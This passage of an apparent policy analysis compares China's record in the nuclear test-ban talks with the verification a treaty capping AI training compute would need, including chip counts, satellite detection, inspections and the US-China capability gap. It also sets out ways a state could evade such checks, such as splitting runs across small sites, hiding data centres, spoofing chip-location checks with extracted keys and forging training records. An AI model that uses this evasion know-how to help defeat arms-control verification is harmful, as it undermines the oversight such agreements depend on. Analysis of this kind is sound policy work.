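| Radionuclide | 80, half of them with sensors for noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases |

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards, while an earthquake usually comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two tend to leave different traces on a seismometer. But a nuclear explosion and a chemical one of the same size leave very similar traces. To tell them apart, analysts need radioactive material, such as xenon gas that has leaked through cracks in the rock. The CTBTO sends data and analysis to member governments, which decide for themselves whether someone has cheated.

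Any member that is still unsure can request an on-site inspection. The CTBTO's Executive Council, which will have 51 member governments, must decide within 96 hours, and the inspectors should arrive within a week of the request. They would look for aftershocks, leaking gases, craters and underground cavities. They have 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70, and they need a separate vote to drill. Managed access applies, and the Council can make a government that abuses the procedure pay for the inspection.

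### China's request for peaceful explosions

The negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) reconstructs them from her own notes and from interviews with ambassadors, including China's Sha Zukang. Johnson had campaigned at Greenpeace for a test ban, but she criticises American tactics as readily as Chinese ones.

China wanted the test ban to exempt nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as reaching minerals or energy deposits. This was a problem because a device for a peaceful explosion is essentially a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried such explosions and given up on them. Sha argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology".

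China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers should have the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, under international monitoring. India, which had described its own 1974 nuclear test as peaceful, then proposed extending the right to any state that had already carried out such an explosion. Iran suggested letting four-fifths of the treaty's members approve an explosion in exceptional cases. Several non-nuclear governments liked Iran's idea until campaigners warned that weapons laboratories could use it to justify continued design work.

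China had wanted the treaty to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, but on 6 June 1996 Sha accepted a "temporary ban" on them, and Canadian diplomats helped China find a compromise. Under the final text, a review conference can consider peaceful explosions if a member asks, but it can recommend them only by consensus. The members would then have to amend the treaty, again by consensus, so a single government could block the change.

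### Sensors and foreign intelligence

China also lost most of the arguments about the monitoring network. It proposed internationally funded satellites and about 60 ground sensors for the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion gives off. These would have given all members information that only a few could collect themselves. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive, and only Pakistan supported them. China opposed infrasound stations until it was clear that the satellites would not be included. Only China's experts opposed noble gas sensors, which they considered costly and of doubtful use, but China eventually accepted them. The nuclear powers agreed to move one seismic station closer to the Chinese test site and another closer to the American one, and in return Russia dropped its proposal for aircraft that would sample the air.

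The dispute over national intelligence was harder to settle. The United States wanted governments to be able to support an inspection request with any information they had, including evidence from their own satellites and spies. China and Pakistan wanted requests to rely only on the international network. Sha accused Washington of making itself the "world police". According to Johnson, China and Pakistan both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. In China's case, the search of the *Yinhe* had taken place only a few months before the talks opened.

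Many developing countries initially sympathised with China because few of them had intelligence services that could produce such evidence. Some then became interested in compromises, such as giving national data less weight than the network's data. In June 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed allowing national evidence if governments had collected it in line with "generally recognised principles of international law". Negotiators understood this to exclude espionage. Ramaker also put on record that inspections must respect national sovereignty. China still had objections but accepted the text. The United States could therefore use a satellite image, but not an informant's report, to support a request to inspect Lop Nur.

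### Thirty votes out of 51

China did better on the voting rule. Challenge inspections of chemical sites go ahead unless the Council votes to stop them. China wanted the reverse for the test ban, with no inspection unless two-thirds of the Council voted for it, and a compulsory period of consultation first. India, Pakistan and Israel also wanted inspections to be a last resort. Israel was an American ally, but it feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facilities.

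Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 required only a simple majority of the Council, or 26 votes if every member took part. Sha called the issue "make or break" and said China would not sign unless the draft changed. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths. China feared that the United States and its allies would dominate the Council. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, disagreed, but Washington didn't want China to walk away as India was doing. In bilateral talks, the two countries agreed to require at least 30 votes in favour. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's text of 28 June.

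The final threshold of 30 votes is halfway between the 26 in the chairman's draft and the 34 that China had asked for. Because only votes in favour count, 22 governments can stop an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the Council and Eastern Europe has seven. Even if all 17 supported a request, it would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where China has long looked for diplomatic support.

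China tended to give way where it was isolated, as on peaceful explosions and noble gas sensors, and to hold out where other governments shared its concerns. According to CISAC, it also stood firm late in the talks in insisting that the treaty take effect only after all the states capable of nuclear testing had joined. Britain and Russia wanted much the same. The final text requires 44 named states to ratify first, including India, which had already made clear that it would not sign. This rule, which China helped to write, has postponed inspections indefinitely.

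### Why did China sign?

The test ban looked like a bad deal for China, which had carried out 45 nuclear tests while the United States had carried out 1,054. Notes from 1993 published by the Federation of American Scientists include an objection, apparently from the Chinese side, that a ban would merely "freeze" American and Russian superiority.

One explanation for China's concessions is concern for its reputation. In *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston asks why governments sometimes cooperate when doing so doesn't increase their military or economic power. Part of his answer is social influence, his term for when a government complies to gain status or avoid shame, even if its private views haven't changed. The test ban is one of his Chinese cases. Zou's account gives him some support. She writes that China wanted to fit in with a world trend towards cooperation and arms reduction,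 and that the world was watching because China was the last of the five nuclear powers to stop testing.

But China also faced material pressure. A former Chinese negotiator, writing in China Daily (2014), recalled that the United States had put "great pressure" on China during the talks. The Japan Times opinion article *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) notes that some observers credited Japan's partial suspension of aid. Such pressure makes it hard to show that reputation alone changed Beijing's mind.

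The timing also suggests that China signed once it had finished the tests it needed. In October 1993 it promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", which gave it about three years. China was still testing then, although the United States, Russia and France had suspended their tests. It carried out two tests in each year of the talks, the last on 29 July 1996, and signed eight weeks later. Finishing these tests explains why China was able to sign, but not why it wanted to. The tests may have been enough for the warheads it was developing then, but not for later designs.

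The ban also restrained other countries. The United States agreed in 1995 to give up even very small nuclear tests, and all five recognised nuclear powers hoped the treaty would limit the Indian and Pakistani programmes. China had a particular interest in restraining India, a neighbour and rival, yet it signed after India had refused to join. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, reports that experts broadly agree China would gain most if all the major powers resumed testing. If so, China gave up a lot by accepting mutual restraint, although Zou says that Beijing also wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy.

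Technical contacts are the weakest explanation. In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories ran exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, including work on verification technology and on protecting nuclear material. Specialists on both sides could learn how a test ban might be monitored and what maintaining warheads without testing would involve. The Japan Times article also repeats a press report that in 1994 William Perry, the US defense secretary, offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests if it signed the test ban. That is second-hand evidence of an offer, and it doesn't show that China accepted it or changed its policy as a result.

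The explanation that best fits the record is that China had finished its test series and was also concerned about its reputation. By the summer of 1996 it could tolerate a halt to testing, and refusing to sign would have made it a conspicuous holdout alongside India. Signing also would not expose China to inspections until 44 states had ratified the treaty.

### China's conduct since 1996

In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The Independent reported that Sha responded by saying China would not test before its own legislature ratified the treaty. The legislature still hasn't ratified it, and European Leadership Network's *Nuclear weapons and non-proliferation in Asia* describes China and the United States as in a stand-off over ratification. China would risk little by ratifying before the United States, because nine ratifications are missing, including those of India,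 Pakistan and North Korea, so the treaty would remain out of force and Lop Nur would remain closed to inspectors. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under international law, states that have signed a treaty should still avoid undermining its purpose, which for this one means not testing.

China has also been slow to bring its monitoring stations into the network. The treaty assigns it 11 stations and a laboratory. The CTBTO must certify that each station meets its standards, and it reports that this process reached its first formal stage in China only in 2013. The first station was certified in December 2016, and five were certified within about a year. CGTN's *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation* presented this as evidence of China's growing contribution. The sixth, an infrasound station at Kunming, was certified in August 2025, twelve years after a ceremony to mark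 its installation.

Global Times (2025) reported that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, went to China in October 2025 to present the Kunming certificate and attend the start of certification for two auxiliary seismic stations, in Xi'an and Shanghai. China is still well behind most other hosts, with six of its 11 stations certified (about 55%), compared with 91% worldwide in June 2025, according to the CTBTO (2025). France has completed all of its stations.

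The stations are easier for China to accept than inspections. They continuously send data abroad from Chinese soil, but the data don't show where missiles are hidden. Other countries' stations would also detect a large Chinese test. The American accusation against China centres on data from a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur.

### The alleged test of June 2020

The US State Department had suspected China of secret testing since 2019. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno accused China of the explosion of 22 June 2020. NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as saying that China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". By comparison, the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons.

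Floyd replied in a statement on 6 February (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the day of the alleged test, though it can miss explosions below about 500 tonnes. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from the station in Kazakhstan. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

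Floyd added that the two small events the network recorded near Lop Nur that day were 12 seconds apart. Their cause was still undetermined, and the CTBTO (2026) neither confirmed the American accusation nor cleared China.

Yeaw attributes the weak signal to *decoupling*, which means setting off a device inside a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. According to SWP, the State Department estimates the yield at 10 tons if the explosion was not decoupled. Decoupling can weaken the signal by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so the yield would be 200 to 400 tons if the explosion was decoupled. SWP argues that this is too large for the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments and so points to a nuclear test, but it accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

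This reasoning is partly circular. The larger figure is right only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. A chemical explosion could easily have a yield of 10 tons.

SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the explosion's chamber collapsing. If so, both signals should have come from the same place, but the coordinates Floyd published put the two events roughly 60 km apart. Position estimates for signals this weak can be far off, so a single source remains possible.

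SWP makes a stronger case that China has a motive to test. China has less test data than the United States or Russia, collected with cruder instruments, and is modernising its arsenal. Satellite images from 2020 to 2024 show new tunnels, boreholes and storage for high explosives at Lop Nur. But similar work has gone on at the American and Russian test sites, and tunnels can also house permitted experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

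On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington accuses China of hiding. The results could help analysts interpret future signals from Lop Nur, but analysts would still need radioactive evidence to show that an explosion was nuclear.

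An inspection could have looked for that evidence in 2020. If the treaty had been in force and both countries had been members, Washington could have taken its seismic data to the Executive Council and sought the 30 votes needed for an inspection. Inspectors arriving within a week might have found radioactive xenon, which decays within weeks. Six years later, they would mostly be searching for an underground cavity and buried radioactivity. They would probably have to drill to confirm either, and drilling needs a second vote.

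China could invite foreign experts to its test site at Lop Nur before the treaty enters into force. The Biden administration offered the other recognised nuclear powers a visit to the American test site in Nevada, and according to SWP, China and Russia both declined.

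## What would a verified AI limit ask China to reveal?

To verify a limit on AI training, other governments would need to know how many AI chips a state has, where it keeps them and what they have been computing. No treaty requires states to disclose this yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would look for. Three proposals contain most of their ideas.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods and estimates how soon each could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into six "layers", each of which should eventually be able to expose cheating even if the others failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains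 a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. They acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign.

Baker and colleagues reduce the problem to four claims that inspectors have to confirm: that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A cheat needs to get round only one of these checks, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check.

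### Counting the chips in a training run

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations per training run, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 achieves in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That means about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 8,000 for a year. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 29,000 H100s draw about 38 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. The chips would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices. If inspectors know that a country has only 10,000 such chips, they can work out that it would need at least 290 days to finish the run.

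The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is a hundred times lower, so 290 chips could reach it in 100 days. Verifying it would therefore require watching far more than the largest AI companies, and the draft bans any concentration of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the limit, but only 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the level above which the draft requires approval and monitoring.

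Counting chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that took 29,000 chips would take about 9,600 a year later and 3,200 the year after that. The cap would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. The draft treaty would restrict research into algorithms to slow this trend, but that research is harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

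A developer can also spread a run over several sites, a technique called distributed training. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could do the run in the example, and each would use only about 6 megawatts. Even if splitting the work required 30% more computing, eight such sites would be enough.

A cap on training also doesn't limit the use of models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and a small one can run on a laptop. To control use, inspectors would have to know about every copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of powerful models inside a few closely guarded data centres, but they think it could take years to develop security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing them.

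### Declaring and finding data centres

China would first have to list its large AI data centres and the chips in each. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry within a year. They have low confidence in this and their other estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases. However, China has never shared the locations of its own. A better reply is that data centres can't move and satellites can already see the large ones, so China would give away little by confirming where they are.

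The chip inventory is more sensitive because it would show how much computing power China has and how far Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones. It could also expose chips that Chinese companies bought in breach of American export controls, and lead investigators to the sellers.

Other governments would then look for data centres missing from the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can usually spot a site with at least 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The run in the example would at first need a site large enough to find, but after one year of better algorithms it would fit in a site just below that size.

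Their finding assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example's 29,000. Electricity records would help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Outsiders can use satellites without China's permission, but China would have to hand over the electricity records, which would also reveal a good deal about its other industries.

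Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But that would not cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies. Another 1.12 million were in Chinese hands but not yet linked to a company, and the example needs less than 3% of those. Inspectors would also have to visit Chinese chip factories, and could learn how many advanced chips China can make.

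### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could check a declaration by visiting data centres and comparing a random sample of chips with the registry. They could then install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody moved chips elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips during a visit, but couldn't tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. They might also see how engineers had connected the chips and where the site's security was weak.

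Location checks are less intrusive. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after five milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, but if someone extracts the key, another machine near the server can answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the technique as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about suspected tracking functions in its chips.

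### Devices on or beside the chips

Inspectors could use security features inside the chips to find out what the chips are doing. A chip would run only approved control software, which would keep a signed record of the programs and data the chip handled. Baker and colleagues think this would give the fullest account of a chip's work. It would also bring inspectors closest to a company's main secrets, which are its model weights, training data and code. A feature called Confidential Computing is supposed to test such material inside the chip and release only the result.

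Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined government. They note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own comparable technology and that of its rival AMD. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties because engineers can build them for security and attach them to existing chips. A network tap records samples of the data passing between chips, which could include secrets. A power sensor reveals much less, but gives only a rough idea of how much work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart expected sensors to take one to three years, and a secure processor that could sit beside each chip and enforce rules to take two to five.

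Small errors in these measurements can add up. A data centre with 50,000 chips provides 5 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 500,000 are too few for the run in the example. But six such data centres would have 3 million unexplained chip-days between them, enough for the whole run.

### Repeating part of the declared work

A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between one saved copy and the next, and see whether they got nearly the same result. If a developer had faked 5% of the intervals and a repeat always exposed a fake, checking 60 intervals would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, they would repeat only 0.6% of the work.

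A clever forgery might pass, though, and researchers are still developing tests to prevent that. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would be ready in one to five years. It also requires more disclosure than any other method, because inspectors need the saved weights, the training data and the code on their computers. They would therefore have to run the repeat on computers that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart thought might take up to six years to build.

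### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could start talking to employees almost at once. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with rewards for those who report violations. Interviews might also catch people whose stories don't match. Private meetings and interviews could both reveal anything an employee knows, so governments would have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask.

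Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team. AI systems may also take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could talk. In China, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret data centre might be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, unless the government agreed to exempt such reports. The draft treaty would extend interviews to AI researchers, to check that they had stopped working on banned subjects.

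National intelligence agencies would look for violations with or without an agreement. Their methods are well established, but other countries can't easily check what they claim to have found.

### The nearest arms-control precedents

| What China would have to accept | Nearest precedent | China's response to the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of data centres and chips | Declarations of chemical plants and nuclear forces | Accepted for chemical plants, resisted for nuclear forces |
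| Satellite and power monitoring | Satellite checks under the 1972 Soviet-American agreement | Never faced as part of a limit on its own weapons |
| Routine visits to data centres | OPCW visits to chemical plants | Accepted |
| Cameras and a permanent presence | Monitoring at missile factories under the INF and START treaties | Never faced |
| Searches of suspected sites | Challenge inspections and test-ban inspections | Accepted the first but never received one, and made the second harder to approve |
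| Devices on or beside chips | Test-ban monitoring stations | Accepted, but slow to bring them into service |
| Repeating declared work | Chemical sampling by the OPCW | Accepted the rule |
| Interviews with staff | OPCW interviews at chemical plants | Accepted, with Chinese officials present |
| Whistleblowing to foreign inspectors | No close treaty precedent | Never faced |

Some of these precedents are much closer than others. Counting chips in a civilian data centre is much like inspecting a chemical plant, which China has allowed hundreds of times. The test-ban stations are a weaker guide to how China would treat a device attached to its chips, because they don't record what happens inside a Chinese factory. The precedent for repeated training is the weakest, because a saved copy of a model may be the most valuable thing its developer owns, while a chemical sample helps inspectors check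 what a plant makes.

### Who would inspect, and who would trust the equipment?

An international agency could do the checking, as the IAEA does for civilian nuclear material, or the United States and China could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The draft treaty combines the two approaches. Its governing council would begin with the United States and China as members, and a technical body would coordinate the checks, but both countries could also verify compliance themselves.

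Inspection by an international agency fits China's record better than inspection by the United States. China has accepted OPCW inspectors under rules that apply to every member, and no arms control treaty has given American inspectors the right to visit Chinese sites. But an international agency depends partly on its members' intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. During the test-ban talks, China fought the use of that kind of evidence.

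If the United States and China checked each other, neither would have to rely on an agency's judgement. But each would open its data centres to the rival with most to gain from stealing a model or learning how to sabotage the site. And if the council needed both members' consent, either could block an inspection of itself, which an accused government can't do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

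Both arrangements need equipment that the two governments trust. American inspectors would have little reason to believe a record signed by a Huawei chip, and China would have the same doubt about Nvidia's. For separate devices, Baker and colleagues suggest that the governments agree on a simple, public design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. The inspected country would control what data the devices sent out, and the inspectors would check the seals for tampering.

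The computers that repeat training would need a stricter version of the same bargain. The inspecting side would supply and run the machines. The inspected country would guard the room, search people as they left and let out only a small amount of information, such as a pass or fail result. China would have to load its best models onto American-supplied computers in a building it controlled, and the United States would have to do the same with Chinese-supplied computers.

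*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could compare the recordings with the declared work, but they would still need another way to find undeclared chips.

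## Is China the weaker side in AI, and does that make openness costly?

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States and its best models are several months behind, but it generates more electricity and installs more industrial robots. It could object to a public count of its chips for the same reason it won't disclose how many warheads it has. But a rival would use a list of chips differently from a map of missile launchers, and Chinese companies already publish the kind of models that most of their American competitors keep secret.

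### How large is the gap?

The gap is largest in chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is wider among leading AI companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

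China can't yet make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million. That share could be around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. These figures overstate America's advantage because Nvidia sells to the whole world.

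Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in spring 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The same model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report.

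Two shorter lags often appear in discussions of China, but neither measures its overall position. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. This compares ways of releasing models rather than countries, since Google and OpenAI have also published weights, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its models closed. In July the British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

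Neither figure covers chips, electricity or models that companies have not yet released. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, which by ChinaTalk's estimate adds about two months to the real American lead. The cyber figure has also changed since July. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

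Popularity rankings make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers users prefer. On a rating of about 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead means that users would choose the American model in roughly 56% of direct comparisons, but their preferences are a weak measure of ability at hard technical work. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above one of Anthropic's leading models on Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to the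 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

Chinese companies have a sixteenth of the compute but are only months behind. IFP calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. Chinese companies then recover about six and a half months through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This has the same effect as two doublings, or four times as many chips. The remaining lag of six and a half months is close to what Epoch AI measures, although the evidence on distillation is scarce.

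The lag could grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months, as Chinese companies face export controls, immature domestic chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The surplus makes it easier to run inefficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, needs about 170 megawatts to match 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly 60% more power per H100 equivalent than the training run in the earlier example used. Qian thinks electricity matters little while chips are so scarce, but Time notes that it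 could become critical if China gets more of them.

The evidence on talent is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

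China leads in deploying industrial robots, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Brookings, a government programme called AI Plus promotes AI in factories, hospitals and public services. American companies lead in paying customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI.

### What a list of chips would reveal

China's dependence on foreign chips gives it a reason to resist an inventory of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Because the range is so wide, Washington would learn a lot from an accurate inventory. Epoch AI also found signs of one smuggling route in trade records. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25,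 while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion.

The list would also show how close China is to making its own chips. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, and that only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If inspectors recorded each chip's model and production date, a rival could work out when the stockpile ran out, which parts were hardest to replace, and therefore which restrictions would hurt most.

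In the American publication ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a better count of China's compute to enforce its existing policies and to learn how China gets around them. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington would use an arms control inventory for the same purposes.

Declaring a data centre could also expose it to sabotage and its operator to sanctions. Losing Horinger would remove about 4% of the compute China had at the end of 2025, while the same amount of compute is well under 1% of the American total. But satellites can already find sites as large as Horinger, so a declaration would reveal more about small sites and about who uses the chips.

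### Hidden chips and hidden missiles

A hidden missile protects a country because it can strike back soon after an attack. A hidden data centre can't, because training a model there could take months and still wouldn't produce a weapon able to destroy a city. China's existing armed forces would be the main deterrent against another country bombing or sabotaging its data centres. A trained model is also easier to protect than a missile, since its owner can keep copies of the weights in many places, though the owner would need surviving chips to run them.

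Hiding its chips benefits China mainly by protecting it from economic pressure, so disclosing them carries a different risk from disclosing missile sites. An attacker needs to use a list of missile sites only once, whereas a government that used a chip inventory to tighten sanctions would do so over months. China could see this happening and stop reporting, although it could not take back the information it had already given. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a promise not to exploit the information is easier to believe when the other side can punish a breach.

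### Published weights

China, the weaker side, has been more open with its models than the United States. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released powerful open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Fudan University notes that the average score on an index of developers' transparency has fallen from 58 to 40. Because DeepSeek published its weights, CAISI could run V4 Pro on cloud computers it chose and check one of the company's reported scores without sending an inspector to China.

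Chinese companies release their models openly mostly for commercial reasons. A company short of chips can't serve huge numbers of customers itself, but it can win users by letting them run its model on their own machines. This kind of openness does little to weaken China militarily, and it doesn't commit the government to anything. Companies can also stop releasing their models this way, and Alibaba already offers some recent ones only through an online service.

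Published weights also don't include information inspectors would need to check a cap on training, such as where the developer trained the model, on which chips and for how long. Epoch AI has an estimate of the computing used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, but none for its successor, released three months later. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and UK AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. This openness would make it harder to enforce an agreement limiting how people use AI.

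### Who would a cap restrain?

Some caps would restrain American companies and leave Chinese ones room to grow. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, all of which Epoch labels speculative except the one for Kimi K2.5.

| Model | Country | Operations in training | Compared with a cap of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | 5 × 10²⁶ | Five times the cap |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About two-thirds |
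| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | About a seventh |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About a seventeenth |

Under a training compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI could not repeat its Grok 4 run, while Alibaba could train a model with almost seven times the compute of Qwen3-Max. A freeze on warheads at present numbers, by contrast, would leave China permanently behind. But all four models exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a cap that low would stop leading companies in both countries from repeating these runs.

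### American secrets

The leader also has secrets to protect, and more of them concern how to build the best models. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months to help train Alibaba's own models. American companies have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning, which Anthropic says has cut the data that copiers can collect by 90–99%. If a model's answers alone can advance a follower by six months, its weights would help far more, and a Chinese inspector who obtained them could close the whole gap at once.

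American companies may therefore oppose inspection as strongly as China does. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces could object too, since inspections might reveal which data centres they use. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 for similar reasons. An agreement would have to limit what inspectors learned about both American models and Chinese chips.

### Well behind, close behind or ahead

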